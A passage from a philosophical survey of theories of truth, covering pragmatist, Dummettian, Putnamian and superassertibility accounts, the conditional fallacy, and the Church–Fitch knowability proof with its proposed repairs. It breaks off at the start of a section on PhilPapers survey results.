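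A deflationist can object that he wants to know where the cat is, so he needs the norm "say that the cat is on the mat only if she is", and similar norms for every other subject. The word "true" lets us state all these norms at once, which is the kind of job deflationists give it. Price argues that the norm of truth shows there is more to truth than this, but norms about cats and planets seem to produce the same friction without mentioning truth. *Truth's dialectical role* (2024) also questions this part of his argument. Price holds that speakers use "true" and "false" to express approval and disapproval of what others assert. The paper proposes instead that they use the words to acknowledge or refuse someone's authority. On this view, if Jill replies "That's true" to Jack, she accepts his word as good enough for others to rely on. The paper argues that truth does have this role in conversation,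 but that the role does not support Price's conclusion against deflationism.

Price thought Peirce's account could not provide an effective norm of this kind. Atkin, in *Intellectual hope as convenient friction*, replies that Price's arguments fail if we read Peirce as describing a hope that guides inquiry. On that reading, Jack and Jill hope their question has an answer they would both eventually settle on, which would explain why they go on investigating and don't just walk away. But they could have this hope whatever the truth of the answer consists in.

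The same applies to Price's norm, which makes Jack and Jill look for a mistake but does not explain what would make either of them mistaken. A correspondence theorist can accept everything Price says about friction and add that Jill is mistaken if the cat is not in the garden. Price would not add this, because he thinks philosophy needs only an account of what the norm does.

### Chang: activities that rely on a claim

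In 2022 Hasok Chang again connected truth to action, holding that claims are true "to the extent that there are operationally coherent activities" that people can perform by relying on them (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry). An activity is operationally coherent, roughly, if its actions fit together in a way that achieves people's aim. This is more definite than James's talk of expediency. On Chang's account, a belief does not count as true just because it cheers someone up, since the person isn't relying on it to carry out an activity.

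Truth then comes in degrees, and theories that contradict each other can both be true to some extent. Sailors have found their way by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth. Their navigation is a highly coherent activity, so on this account it is true to some extent that the stars go round the Earth. The equivalence schema then seems to imply that to some extent they do. Chang could say that the sailors rely only on a claim about how the stars look from a ship, and that this claim is simply true. But to separate it from the false claim about a turning sphere, we seem to need what we know about the stars as well as the success of the voyage. Russell made a similar point in 1910, when he said that scientists think a useful hypothesis works because of the part of it that is true.

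Chang insists that his pragmatism is realist because it requires our ideas to answer to experience and realities. Navigation depends on where the stars and the ship are, whatever the sailors think. A correspondence theorist will ask why the truth of the sailors' claims should consist in the success of the voyage rather than in what made it succeed.

### Rivals or answers to another question

The encyclopedia's entry concludes that pragmatists say plausible things about how we test for truth and what we do when we call something true, but that their account of what truth consists in is much weaker. On this view, much of their quarrel with correspondence is a misunderstanding. Peirce's remark that correspondence is nominally correct supports this, and some recent philosophers have argued that the two kinds of account are compatible.

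Pragmatist and correspondence accounts of truth are not always compatible. Dewey says that a mechanic's suspicion that a pump has failed is not true until she tests it, while the correspondence theorist says that it was true as soon as the pump failed. Rorty and Price disagree with the correspondence theorist in another way. They think it is a mistake to ask what truth consists in, because no answer would affect what anyone does. The example of a man who follows a cow-path to a house gives some reason to doubt this. An account of how true beliefs relate to things like houses and paths seems to be part of the explanation of why acting on those beliefs so often succeeds. A deflationist can reply that the man found the house because he believed that the path led to one and it did, which explains his success without mentioning truth. But this explanation still mentions the house, which would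 be left out of an explanation that mentioned only how well the belief had stood up to inquiry.

Pragmatists who want to say what truth consists in must specify how good an inquiry has to be for its result to count as true. Putnam answered in 1981 that the conditions would have to be ideal.

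## Truth as justification under ideal conditions

Putnam's answer grew out of a view about meaning. Sankey recounts in *Putnam's Internal Realism in Retrospect* that Putnam was working closely with Michael Dummett's ideas at the time. Putnam had come to agree with Dummett that understanding a sentence means knowing what would verify it, not what would make it true. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this view as a serious drawback that Putnam accepted in order to solve the problem of reference. Dummett had an independent argument for the view, which he directed against realism about truth.

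### Dummett's argument from understanding

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If people understand a sentence, their understanding must be able to show in how they use it.
2. According to the realist, to understand a sentence is to grasp the condition under which it is true, and for some sentences this condition might obtain although nobody could ever recognise that it did.
3. People can show that they grasp a condition only by recognising it when it obtains, or by knowing how to put themselves in a position to.
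4. So nobody could show a grasp of a condition that nobody could recognise.
5. So we understand sentences by grasping conditions that we could recognise, and truth, as we understand it, cannot go beyond what we could recognise.

As *The Manifestation Challenge* recounts, the opening premise draws on Wittgenstein, who held that "the meaning of a word is its use in the language". Dummett defended it by arguing that we learn language from how others use it. If part of what Jill means by "cat" could never show in her use of the word, she and Jack might agree in everything they ever said about cats and still mean different things, and neither could find out. The premise allows that understanding is a state of mind, as long as that state makes some difference to what a person would say or do. It therefore does not reduce understanding to outward behaviour, though critics often complain that it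 does.

Read this way, the premise is plausible, but it makes step 3 harder to defend. Jill can't check whether there is uranium in some very distant region. Yet she can identify uranium on Earth, she infers that if there is uranium in the region then something there is radioactive, and she says that she will never find out. A realist thinks she behaves just as someone would who understood a condition but couldn't tell whether it was met. Dummett can reply that she would behave the same way if she knew only what would count as evidence. If so, her behaviour is consistent with both views, and step 3 needs more support than the requirement that understanding show in behaviour.

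Realists also reply that understanding a compound sentence can rest on understanding its parts. In Conant and Żegleń's collection *Hilary Putnam* (2002), Wolfgang Künne shows that understanding the parts is not always enough. Wittgenstein's example "It's five o'clock on the sun" is meaningless, though every word in it is familiar. Künne adapts it to "It's five o'clock where I am, and the sun is where I am". Each half makes sense, but the whole does not, because it would imply that it is five o'clock on the sun.

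Künne therefore relies on negation. We understand "There is intelligent life beyond the Earth" because an observer in the right place could verify it. A sentence makes sense exactly when its negation does, so we also understand "There is no intelligent life beyond the Earth", even if no observation could establish it.

This shows that the negative sentence has a meaning, but not that it has the meaning the realist gives it. Dummett took his model from intuitionist mathematics, where to understand "not p" is to know what would rule p out. On this model, the meaning of the whole still depends on the parts, and no part goes beyond what someone could recognise. The realist has to show that people understand "not" in the classical way. There is some evidence that they do, since most people will say that either there is life elsewhere or there isn't, without asking whether anyone could find out.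 Dummett thought a theory of meaning may criticise such a habit, but someone who starts from the idea that meaning shows in use is not well placed to dismiss such a common use.

How much the argument proves also depends on what "could recognise" means. In 1893 a jury acquitted Lizzie Borden of killing her father and stepmother with an axe, and we may never know whether she did it. If truth required evidence available today, there might be no truth about this. Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, argues that an account of understanding based on abilities need not have this result, because circumstances can prevent people from using an ability they have. If someone tells me that a man is standing behind me, I can check by turning round, although he will then be in front of me. Likewise, a person today who could recognise an axe murder has the ability that matters for understanding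 the claim that Borden committed one, but was born too late to use it in her case. On this reading, Dummett's argument shows at most that, for any truth, someone suitably placed could recognise it. Wright admits that it is still hard to know what to think about the past.

### Putnam's internal realism

In 1981 Putnam described truth as "an idealization of rational acceptability", rather than as what is rationally acceptable now. Three thousand years ago it was probably rational to believe that the Earth was flat. If that had been enough to make the belief true, the Earth would have changed shape since. Sankey adds that the idealisation keeps knowledge distinct from justified belief, since a belief may be justified by everyday standards but not meet the ideal standard.

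Künne points out that the flat Earth example shows only that truth is not ordinary justification. Putnam's positive case depended on his attack on the alternative, which he called metaphysical realism. On that view truth is "radically non-epistemic", as he put it in *Realism and Reason*, so even a theory that met every standard perfectly might be false. He meant his argument about reinterpreting an ideal theory to exclude this possibility.

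Putnam also considered whether we might all be brains in a vat, with a computer producing our experiences. Such a brain's word "vat" would have no causal connection with real vats, so he held that it could not refer to them. If the brain thought "I am a brain in a vat", its thought would therefore be false. But like Davidson's argument from causes, this doesn't cover a case in which scientists took over a person's brain only last night. Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out only one way our best-supported beliefs might be false. It doesn't show that their truth consists in being well supported.

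Putnam called his view internal realism because he thought we can only ask what objects there are from within some theory or description. He wrote that objects do not exist independently of our conceptual schemes. Michael Devitt replied in 1983 that this was a kind of idealism, as the bibliography site PhilPapers notes. The claim that truth is justification under ideal conditions does not obviously require this claim about objects. Someone could hold that there were mountains before there were any conceptual schemes, and explain the truth of this by how well people could justify it.

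The meaning of "ideal" was less clear. Putnam first compared ideal conditions to frictionless planes, which physicists can approach but never reach, and many readers thought he meant Peirce's limit of inquiry. In *Realism with a Human Face* (1990), Putnam rejected this reading and said that "ideal" was only a metaphor. He meant that some situations are better than others for judging a particular statement. To judge whether there is a chair in his study, for example, he should be in the study with the light on, have good eyesight and a clear head, and look.

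So Putnam held that every statement has conditions that are good for judging it, but not that the same conditions are good for judging every statement. Künne illustrates the difference with a fresco that workers discover in a catacomb. In dim light they can measure it but can't see what it depicts. A bright light would show what it depicts but destroy it within seconds, before anyone could measure it. This is a problem even for Putnam's modest version, because a statement that gives both the fresco's size and its subject may be true even though no situation is good for judging it. Künne suggests that Putnam should also count as true whatever follows from statements that people could justify separately.

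### Why Putnam gave it up

Putnam had abandoned internal realism by the early 1990s, partly because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he could not explain what makes conditions ideal. Suppose that good conditions for judging whether there is a chair in the study include having working eyes. If the fact that Putnam's eyes work does not depend on whether anyone could be justified in believing it, then at least one truth does not consist in justification. He would also be describing his own relation to the world from outside, which he had said nobody can do. If instead it is true that his eyes work because he would be justified in believing it in good conditions, he has to say what makes *those* conditions good, and he never gets beyond his own standards. Putnam later called this second reading of his view "solipsistic". Walker's objection to coherence theories has the same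 structure, but concerns facts about what people believe instead of facts about their eyes.

Putnam's own explanation of "ideal" contains a smaller circle. In 1991 he explained that a situation is ideal for judging a statement if it puts us in a good position to find out whether the statement is true. This circularity would ruin a definition of truth, but Putnam said he was claiming only that truth and rational acceptability are interdependent notions. Künne compares them, on Putnam's behalf, to the descriptions "half full" and "half empty". A glass is half full exactly when it is half empty, and nobody can understand one description without the other, yet neither defines the other. The circle is therefore harmless, but Putnam's claim then contains little for a correspondence theorist to reject, because if there is a chair in the study, people in a good position to tell will believe that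 there is one, whatever truth consists in.

Brons describes another difficulty for Putnam, who in 1981 required a system of beliefs to fit our experience as well as to be coherent. If our concepts already shape our experience, it can't serve as an independent check on them. If they don't, then checking beliefs against experience means comparing them with a reality we have not conceptualised, which Putnam had said makes no sense. He eventually held that perception involves concepts and also puts us in direct contact with things such as chairs.

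Putnam also gave the sentence "There is no intelligent life beyond the Earth" as a counterexample. Such life might have been possible on other planets but simply never have arisen. The sentence would then be true, but it is hard to see what could justify anyone in believing it, since there would be no law of nature against such life for people to discover. Künne notes that this shows only that a truth *might* be beyond justification, not that any truth is. Wright thinks that even this needs more argument. With a good enough theory of how life begins and enough information about the planets, someone might be justified in thinking life elsewhere very unlikely. To complete the counterexample, Putnam would have to say that even the best possible evidence could not settle the matter, or that it could be misleading.

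In lectures he published in 1994, Putnam said that if the sentence about Lizzie Borden is true, it is true simply because she killed her parents with an axe. He argued that we can understand how some truths escape detection if we can understand how some killers do.

### Superassertibility

Crispin Wright's notion of superassertibility explains truth in terms of justification without appeal to ideal conditions. A statement is superassertible if people could obtain a warrant for it that would survive any further checking.

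Suppose Jack sees a cat on the mat and believes it is Tibbles. He then hears that a neighbour has a cat that looks just like Tibbles, so his belief loses its warrant. He reads the name on the cat's collar, and his belief is warranted again. His belief is superassertible if he could reach a point where it is warranted and nothing more he could learn would take the warrant away. He need not know that he has reached that point, so the account does not guarantee that anyone can tell which beliefs are true.

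A warrant can survive every extension of the evidence even if someone could always extend it further, so the account does not need a final state of information at which everything is settled. Similarly, the numbers 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on never fall below 0.4, although the sequence has no last member. The account also lets each proposition have its own point after which no further evidence would defeat its warrant, so it does not need a single situation that is good for judging everything.

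Misleading evidence creates a problem, however. After Jack has read the collar, a normally honest friend might tell him that someone swapped the collars as a joke. If Jack has no reason to distrust the friend, he loses his warrant for believing that the cat is Tibbles, even if it is. He could regain it by learning that the friend was lying. So for his warrant to last, his initial evidence must already include whatever would expose any misleading evidence he might come across. If there is no limit to the misleading evidence, no ordinary body of evidence is enough, and a complete body of evidence is very similar to the ideal end point that the account was supposed to avoid. A defender could allow a warrant to lapse as long as further evidence would always restore it, but would then have to explain why the evidence must eventually favor the true belief.

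### The conditional fallacy

Some accounts hold that a proposition is true if and only if people would believe it if conditions were ideal. These accounts face a logical difficulty, known as the conditional fallacy, when they are applied to the proposition that conditions are not ideal.

1. A proposition is true if and only if people would believe it if conditions were ideal.
2. Conditions are not ideal.
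3. So, by the equivalence schema, the proposition that conditions are not ideal is true.
4. So, by the definition, people would believe that conditions are not ideal if conditions were ideal.
5. But if conditions were ideal, that proposition would be false, and people so well placed would not believe it.

If ideal conditions are possible, lines 4 and 5 contradict each other. Anyone who keeps the definition has to give up line 2, so a definition of truth would prove that conditions are already ideal. Alvin Plantinga reached this conclusion in 1982 by applying the definition to the proposition that conditions *are* ideal. People in ideal conditions would believe this proposition, so by the definition it is true now.

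Wright shows that the fault lies in the form of the definition, not in its connection with justification. The same form appears in the claim that a proposition is true if and only if an omniscient being would believe it if one existed. Such a being would believe that it existed, so the claim implies that there is one, but nobody should accept this as a proof of God's existence.

The difficulty arises whenever fulfilling the condition would change whether the proposition is true, and Putnam's modest version does not avoid it. Suppose nobody is in his study. If good conditions for judging this include being in the study and looking, then anyone in those conditions would rightly believe that somebody was there. The definition then implies that it is not true that the study is empty. A camera would solve this problem, but not the one raised by the proposition that nobody ever gathers any evidence.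 That proposition would be true in a world without inquirers, but anyone who gathered evidence for it would make it false. So superassertibility does not match truth in every possible world either.

Wright's repair is to say only what holds if the conditions obtain:

If someone judged a proposition in good enough conditions, it would be true if and only if they believed it.

If conditions were ideal, the proposition that they are not ideal would be false and nobody would believe it, as the repaired principle requires. Likewise, if someone were in the study looking round, the proposition that the study was empty would be false, and they would not believe it. Wright argues that the same repair deals with a well-known proof that not every truth can be known.

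The repaired principle no longer defines truth, since it does not explain what makes it true that the study is empty while nobody is looking. It also has little content unless we can describe the good conditions without mentioning truth. If "good enough" just means whatever it takes to be right about the study, even the most extreme realist can accept it. Wright therefore requires that we be able to describe the conditions by building on our ordinary idea of what a reliable judgement needs, such as good light and working eyes. With that requirement, the principle still conflicts with metaphysical realism, because it implies that an ideal theory could not be false.

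Timothy Williamson objects that even the best observers may sometimes go wrong for no reason that anyone could specify, just as an expert cyclist may fall off on a good road. Wright answers that one can weaken the principle to the claim that people would *usually* be right. This is sensible, but it makes the principle harder to distinguish from the view that good eyesight in daylight is reliable, which a correspondence theorist can accept.

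### Justification and bivalence

| Account | A proposition is true if | What it must explain without using truth |
|---|---|---|
| Dummett | someone suitably placed could recognise that it is | what it is to recognise something |
| Putnam in 1981 | people would be justified in believing it in good enough conditions | what makes conditions good |
| Superassertibility | obtainable evidence warrants it and would go on doing so | what makes evidence a warrant |

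Dummett's account works best in mathematics, where a person can check a proof by seeing whether each step follows the rules. Outside mathematics, evidence is rarely conclusive, and a detective can recognise that the butler committed a murder only if it is true that he did. Defenders of superassertibility appeal instead to warrant, which a false belief can also have. But they still need to explain why a fingerprint gives the detective some warrant for suspecting the butler and a horoscope gives none. The obvious explanation is that fingerprints are more likely to lead to the truth, but that is circular if warrant is being used to explain truth.

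They could appeal instead to what people learn when they learn a language. Replying to Künne, Putnam said that nobody can grasp a sentence such as "This is a chair" without some implicit grasp of what justifies saying it. On this view, understanding the sentence includes knowing that seeing a chair entitles us to use it. That may explain the simplest warrants without mentioning truth, but it doesn't explain why we should trust colours seen in daylight more than colours seen by candlelight. If the reason is that judgements made in daylight agree better with one another and with later checks, then truth depends on how well judgements fit together, and the objections to coherence theories apply. Putnam himself concluded that truth is connected with justification but is not the same as justification, even when idealised.

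None of these accounts guarantees bivalence. If a proposition is true only when someone could recognise its truth, then we can't be sure that either it or its negation is true unless we are sure that someone could recognise one of them. Dummett was careful not to go further and say that some propositions are neither true nor false. Putnam was less careful, as one of his examples shows. A watch is standing on the end of a table, and nobody has decided whether this counts as lying on the table. Künne explains that on Putnam's 1981 view, the statement that the watch is lying on the table is neither true nor false. But if it is not true that the watch is lying on the table, then by the equivalence schema the watch is not lying on the table. The negation is therefore true, so the statement is false.

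Someone who identifies truth with superassertibility has to avoid the same problem. Suppose that no obtainable evidence would settle whether Lizzie Borden was the killer. Then neither the proposition that she was nor the proposition that she wasn't is superassertible. By the schema, it follows both that she wasn't and that it is not the case that she wasn't, which is a contradiction. The defender therefore has to deny that the evidence was unobtainable, perhaps because someone in the house in 1892 could have seen what happened. This reply is much harder to make about events that no one could have observed.

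## Truths that nobody could know

Jane Austen wrote some number of sentences on 17 November 1807, perhaps ten, perhaps none. If nobody counted and the pages are gone, nobody can now find out how many. So one proposition of the form "Austen wrote exactly n sentences that day" seems to be true, although no such proposition coheres with anything that anyone believes or is ever likely to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coherence uses this example against coherence theories.

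The example is equally a problem for the other epistemic accounts. Further inquiry would not bring investigators to agree on a number, and nobody can now obtain a warrant for any particular answer. Only a coherence theory based on the beliefs of an omniscient being avoids the problem, since such a being would know the number.

### Replies about Austen's sentences

Coherence theorists can say that the example begs the question, because it assumes that a proposition can be true without cohering with anyone's beliefs. The encyclopedia's entry suggests this reply and says that critics should instead find fault with the arguments for the coherence theory. But the example works without that assumption. Coherence theorists believe that Austen wrote some definite number of sentences that day. If no particular answer is true, then by the equivalence schema she did not write none, did not write one,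 and so on through all the numbers. Their beliefs therefore lead to a contradiction unless they change the logic. Young's argument from meaning for the coherence theory is much less certain than the belief that she wrote some number of sentences.

Peirce raised the problem in 1878, asking about forgotten details of history and other "buried secrets". He answered that we should not suppose that any given question with a clear meaning would remain unsettled if investigation were carried far enough. He pointed out that only a few years earlier, nobody would have expected to learn what distant stars are made of. This is good advice for a historian, but starlight brings us evidence about the stars, whereas the evidence about Austen's day may no longer exist anywhere. It may be reasonable to hope for an answer to each question, but not to expect answers to all of them. If truth *consists* in what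 investigators would agree on, any question that investigation would never settle has no true answer.

Misak's version of Peirce's account requires only that a true belief would withstand doubt if we took inquiry as far as it was fruitful. But if "we" means people alive now, no inquiry into how many sentences Austen wrote would be fruitful, and the belief that she wrote ten would withstand doubt no better than the belief that she wrote eleven. If "we" includes people who might have been in the room in 1807, the true answer is the number that someone watching her write would have counted.

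This wider reading gives the question an answer, but it is open to objection. An observer at Austen's elbow might have slowed her down and so counted a different number from the one she actually wrote, which is the conditional fallacy again. If the observer would not have disturbed her, the account meets the same objection as Peirce's did over the speed of light, since the observer would have counted ten because she wrote ten.

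The remaining reply is to give up bivalence and say that no answer about Austen's sentences is true or false. This avoids the contradiction only with a change of logic. One option is to deny that "It is not true that she wrote ten" implies "She did not write ten", which means restricting the equivalence schema. Another is to use intuitionistic logic, in which nobody may assert "She wrote none, or one, or two, and so on up to a thousand" without a way to find out which.

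Giving up bivalence also makes truths about the past depend on what happens to the records. While the pages lay on Austen's desk, anyone could have counted the sentences, so the question had an answer. If someone used the pages to light a fire that evening, the question lost its answer, although what Austen had done that day had not changed. The theorist could say that a question keeps any answer that people could once have found, but this is the wider reading of Misak's conditional, which has the same drawback.

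### The Church–Fitch proof

The Austen example depends on lost evidence, but facts that anyone could easily check can also lead to truths that nobody could know. Knowles (2024), in *Knowability paradox, decidability solution?*, supposes that his sock drawer contains 55 socks and that nobody ever knows this. Then the proposition "The drawer contains 55 socks, and nobody ever knows that it does" is true. But to know it, someone would have to know that the drawer contains 55 socks, which would make the second half false.

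The logician Frederic Fitch published the general argument in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002), he got it in 1945 from an anonymous referee, who was identified sixty years later as Alonzo Church. Fitch used it to protect a theory of value from counterexamples and apparently saw nothing paradoxical in it. After W. D. Hart and Colin McGinn rediscovered it in 1976, philosophers began to use it against the view that all truths are verifiable.

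In the proof, "Kp" means that somebody at some time knows that p.

1. If a proposition is true, it is possible that somebody at some time knows it. (This is the knowability principle, which the proof tests.)
2. p and not Kp. (We assume that p is a truth that nobody ever knows.)
3. It is possible that K(p and not Kp). (This follows from line 1, because the whole of line 2 is a true proposition.)
4. K(p and not Kp). (We suppose this in order to see what would follow.)
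5. Kp, and K(not Kp). (Whoever knows a conjunction knows each half of it.)
6. Kp, and not Kp. (Nobody can know something false, so the second half of line 5 implies "not Kp".)
7. Not K(p and not Kp). (Line 6 is a contradiction, so the supposition in line 4 is false.)
8. Necessarily, not K(p and not Kp). (Lines 4 to 7 use no premise about what the world happens to be like, and whatever we can prove without such premises is necessary.)
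9. It is not possible that K(p and not Kp). (What is necessarily false is impossible.)
10. There is no p such that p and not Kp. (Line 9 contradicts line 3, so if line 1 is true, line 2 must be false whatever p is.)
11. For every p, if p then Kp. (In classical logic this is equivalent to line 10.)

Anyone who accepts line 1 therefore has to accept that every truth is known by somebody at some time, including the number of socks in every drawer. People who say that all truths are within reach of inquiry want to allow that some are never discovered, but the proof seems to show that they can't consistently hold both views. Timothy Williamson calls this an "embarrassment" for their theories and not a paradox, since it was never part of common sense that every truth is knowable. Replacing knowledge with justification doesn't help much, because similar proofs, cited in the encyclopedia's entry,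 apply to what people rationally believe.

Church himself doubted line 5. Goodsell, Hawthorne and Yli-Vakkuri (2024), in *Unknowable Truths*, quote his remark that "it is an empirical fact that there are fools", and a foolish enough person might believe a conjunction without believing either half. They take the doubt seriously and offer another argument against line 1, which does not use line 5.

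Let A be a truth so detailed that it could be true only if every actual truth were true. Let D be the proposition that nobody ever knows anything and the mass of the Sun is exactly x kilograms, for some number x. "D or A" is true because A is true, so by line 1 there is a possible situation in which somebody knows that D or A. D is false in that situation, since somebody knows something. People can know only truths, so "D or A" is true there, and since D is false, A must be true. Every actual truth is therefore true in that situation. If nobody ever actually knew that D or A, that would be one of those truths, and nobody would know it there either. But somebody there does know it, so somebody must actually know it.

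The same reasoning applies to every value of x, and nobody will ever think about more than a few of these propositions, so line 1 is false. The argument assumes that there is such a truth as A, but it works even if the world is full of fools.

Most people who want to keep some version of line 1 have tried one of four repairs.

| Proposed by | Change | Where it stops the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Tennant | line 1 covers only propositions that somebody could know without contradiction | line 3 |
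| Dummett | line 1 covers only basic statements | line 3 |
| Edgington | if p is actually true, somebody could know that p is actually true | line 6 |
| Williamson | the logic is intuitionistic | line 11 |

### Limiting which truths must be knowable

In 1997 Neil Tennant called a proposition Cartesian if no contradiction follows from supposing that somebody knows it, and he limited line 1 to Cartesian propositions, which excludes the one in line 2. Michael Hand and Jonathan Kvanvig objected that the only reason for the limit is to avoid the proof. Tennant answered that realists and their opponents disagree about whether a truth can be unknowable because of its subject matter, as the truth about the number of Austen's sentences seems to be. He said they were never arguing about propositions that logic alone makes unknowable.

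That is a fair description of the debate, but it is less useful for saying what truth is. If being true consists in being knowable, the account has to cover every truth, including the one about the unknown socks. Tennant's limited principle doesn't explain what makes that one true.

Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, shows that the propositions Tennant's limit excludes all have the same form. In several standard logics of knowledge and belief, a person cannot know a proposition q exactly when q is equivalent to "q, but this person doesn't believe that q", which philosophers call a Moore sentence, after G. E. Moore. This result is less informative than it sounds, because knowledge in these logics is just true belief. If the person cannot know q, then q can be true only when the person doesn't believe it, so adding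 "but this person doesn't believe that q" changes nothing. The result identifies which propositions the limit excludes but gives no independent reason to exclude them.

Williamson argued in 2000 that the limited principle still leads to a contradiction. Suppose there is a fragment of Roman pottery at a certain spot and nobody ever knows this. Let n be the number of books now on his desk. The proposition "There is a fragment there, and if anybody ever knows that there is, n is even" is then true in the logician's sense of "if", because the fragment is there and nobody ever knows it. Anybody who knew this proposition would know that the fragment is there, so n would be even. If somebody could know it, then, n could be even, and a number that could be even is even. But the same reasoning with "odd" in place of "even" shows that n is odd. Tennant replied that one of the two propositions is not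 Cartesian. If n is 13, for example, knowing the proposition about "even" would imply that 13 is even, which is a contradiction. This reply works if the truths of arithmetic are truths of logic.

Dummett's 2001 proposal does explain what makes the proposition about the socks true. He applied the knowability principle only to basic statements and defined the truth of complex statements in terms of simpler ones, so that a conjunction, for example, is true if both its halves are. However, this excludes from the principle many complex statements that people can obviously know, and Dummett has to say which statements are basic.

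Dummett held that a basic statement is true if *and only if* somebody could know it. Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno show that, with two further assumptions, this implies that every basic truth is known. Suppose that p is basic and true but nobody ever knows it. By Dummett's principle, somebody could know p. If people who know something always know that they know it, somebody could also know that p is known. If "p is known" is itself basic, then by Dummett's principle it is true, which contradicts the supposition. Dummett could plausibly deny that people who know something always know that they know it, since small children often don't.

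Fan (2026), in *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes*, keeps line 1 but restricts "every proposition" to those that people could grasp as candidates for knowledge. Two propositions can each meet this condition while their conjunction does not, because knowing the conjunction would be self-defeating or would need more attention and memory than anyone has. Fan uses a model with three possible situations to prove that line 1, restricted in this way, no longer implies line 11. In the first situation, two propositions are true and nobody knows either. Somebody could know one of them in the second situation and the other in the third, but nobody could know both together.

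Fan's approach also deals with a related puzzle from Lloyd Humberstone. Suppose Jack and Jill between them know every truth. If Jack doesn't know some truth p and Jill doesn't know some truth q, then neither knows the true conjunction "p and q", which contradicts the supposition. So one of them must know every truth alone. Fan avoids this absurd conclusion by denying that the conjunction has to be graspable.

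The restriction deals with two puzzles at once, which is some evidence that it is not arbitrary. But anyone who understands both halves of the proposition about the socks seems to understand the whole, and Fan accepts that the whole is intelligible. Fan also concedes that we can grasp a proposition about a past event that left no trace, even though nobody could know it. If so, the truth about Austen's sentences is a counterexample to the principle even on Fan's interpretation. Tennant's limit doesn't exclude this truth either, since it is Cartesian, and Dummett's doesn't, since it looks as basic as any statement about the past.

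### Knowledge from another possible situation

Dorothy Edgington proposed in 1985 that line 1 should say that if p is actually true, somebody could know that p is *actually* true. An onlooker who isn't playing in a card game may know that John has the best hand and that none of the players knows it. Likewise, somebody in another possible situation might know that in our situation the drawer contains 55 socks and nobody ever knows it. This is not a contradiction, because the person who knows is not in our situation.

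It is hard to explain how someone in a merely possible situation could think about ours. If she says "actually", she refers to her own situation, and nothing in ours affects her. Edgington later answered that the two situations could share a history up to the point where they diverge. That would let the person refer to our situation, but she would still need to know how ours continued. Suppose a friend of Austen's sits down beside her in 1807 and counts ten sentences. The friend knows how many sentences Austen wrote with a friend beside her. To know how many Austen wrote in our situation, the friend would have to know what would have happened if she had stayed at home.

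Goodsell and colleagues raise a different problem. On David Kaplan's definition of "actually", "Actually p" expresses the same trivial proposition whenever p is true. Edgington's principle then amounts only to the claim that somebody could know a tautology, which no realist denies. She would need a different account of "actually", and they doubt a suitable one exists.

### Intuitionistic logic

Williamson pointed out in 1982 that the step from line 10 to line 11 depends on classical logic. Line 10 rules out "p and not Kp". So if p is true, "not Kp" is false, which gives "not not Kp". Classical logic lets us remove the double negation and conclude that Kp, but intuitionistic logic does not. An intuitionist can therefore accept line 1 without concluding that every truth is known by somebody.

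The intuitionist must still accept line 10, that there are no unknown truths. Williamson suggested that intuitionists could express our ignorance by saying that not every truth is known, which in their logic is consistent with line 10. But even in intuitionistic logic, line 10 also implies that if nobody ever knows that p, then it is not the case that p. Suppose that nobody ever knows how many sentences Austen wrote. Then, for every number n, it is not the case that she wrote exactly n sentences. To avoid this conclusion, an intuitionist has to refuse to say that nobody will ever know, even if all the evidence has disappeared.

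This is easier to accept in mathematics. *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic* (2014) attributes the paradox to a classical reading of principles about intuitionistic truth. If "p is true" means that we have a proof of p, then unknown truths are impossible. But the number of socks in a drawer doesn't seem to depend on whether anyone has a proof of it.

In 2009 Dummett accepted line 10 and its consequences. He took "not P" to mean that we could never, even in principle, be in a position to assert P. Goodsell and colleagues test this reading on the claim that there is no rock that nobody ever thinks of. The claim is plainly false, since there are countless such rocks deep underground and on distant planets. On Dummett's reading it becomes plausible, because we would have to think of such a rock to give an example of one. That seems a good reason to reject the reading.

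They also show that most of their argument about "D or A" is valid in intuitionistic logic. The intuitionist has to say that for every value of x, it is not the case that nobody ever knows that D or A. But for most values of x, nobody will ever think of the proposition.

### Whether coherence theories fall to the proof

Church's result applies to more than knowledge. If only truths can have a property, a conjunction can have it only if both conjuncts do, and some truth lacks it, then some truth could not possibly have it. This does not refute the coherence theory, because on that theory every truth coheres with the specified set. The proof becomes relevant only if the theorist adds that people can always find out whether a proposition coheres with their beliefs. That claim was the usual reason for saying that coherence theorists must reject realism about truth.

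That addition is false on a version such as Young's. Suppose Jill has counted 30 socks in the left half of a drawer and Jack has counted 25 in the right half, and both rightly believe that nobody will ever work out the total. Their beliefs together entail that there are 55 socks in the drawer and that nobody ever knows this. If those beliefs belong to the specified set, the theory counts this conjunction as true. But anyone who put the beliefs together would know the total and so make the conjunction false.

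So Young's version can survive the proof by allowing that some truths are unknowable. But his argument for it assumes that speakers can recognise the conditions under which a proposition is true, and nobody could recognise that an unknowable proposition is true, so the theory would need another argument. Allowing unknowable truths also would not help with Austen, since no combination of people's beliefs entails how many sentences she wrote.

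Theories that appeal to the limit of inquiry do worse, because they imply that the conjunction is not true, although it is. Investigators who had taken inquiry as far as it could go would have counted the socks, so they would not believe that nobody ever knows the total. A coherence theorist who appeals to an omniscient being can accept line 11, since that being knows every truth, including the number of socks.

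Knowles suggests accepting that the truth about the socks is unknowable and denying that this matters. Anyone can open the drawer, count the socks, and find that the conjunction is false, either because there aren't 55 or because somebody now knows that there are. The proposition is therefore decidable, even though nobody could know that it is true. This argument defends the view that only decidable statements are true or false, which Knowles takes to be Dummett's central claim. As Knowles accepts, it does not defend an epistemic account of what makes a statement true *rather than* false. Wright's repaired principle has the same limitation, although it is consistent with the proof, since someone who looked in the drawer would not believe the conjunction. A correspondence theorist can say that the conjunction is true because of what is in the drawer and what people never find out, and a deflationist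 can agree without adding a theory of correspondence.

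## What the ordinary use of 'true' supports

Most people would say that a claim about the number of socks in a drawer is true because of the socks, whether or not anyone counts them. The main argument for the correspondence theory has always been that it is obvious. Its defenders have seldom argued for it directly, and have mostly answered objections and attacked rival theories. But this argument works only if people do find the theory obvious, and if nothing weaker would explain why they do.

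### How many philosophers accept the theory

In 2009 the PhilPapers survey asked philosophers whether they accepted or leaned towards a correspondence, deflationary or epistemic view of truth, and 931 philosophers at 99 departments took part. The 2020 survey invited 7,685 philosophers from a much wider range of departments, and 1,785 completed it.

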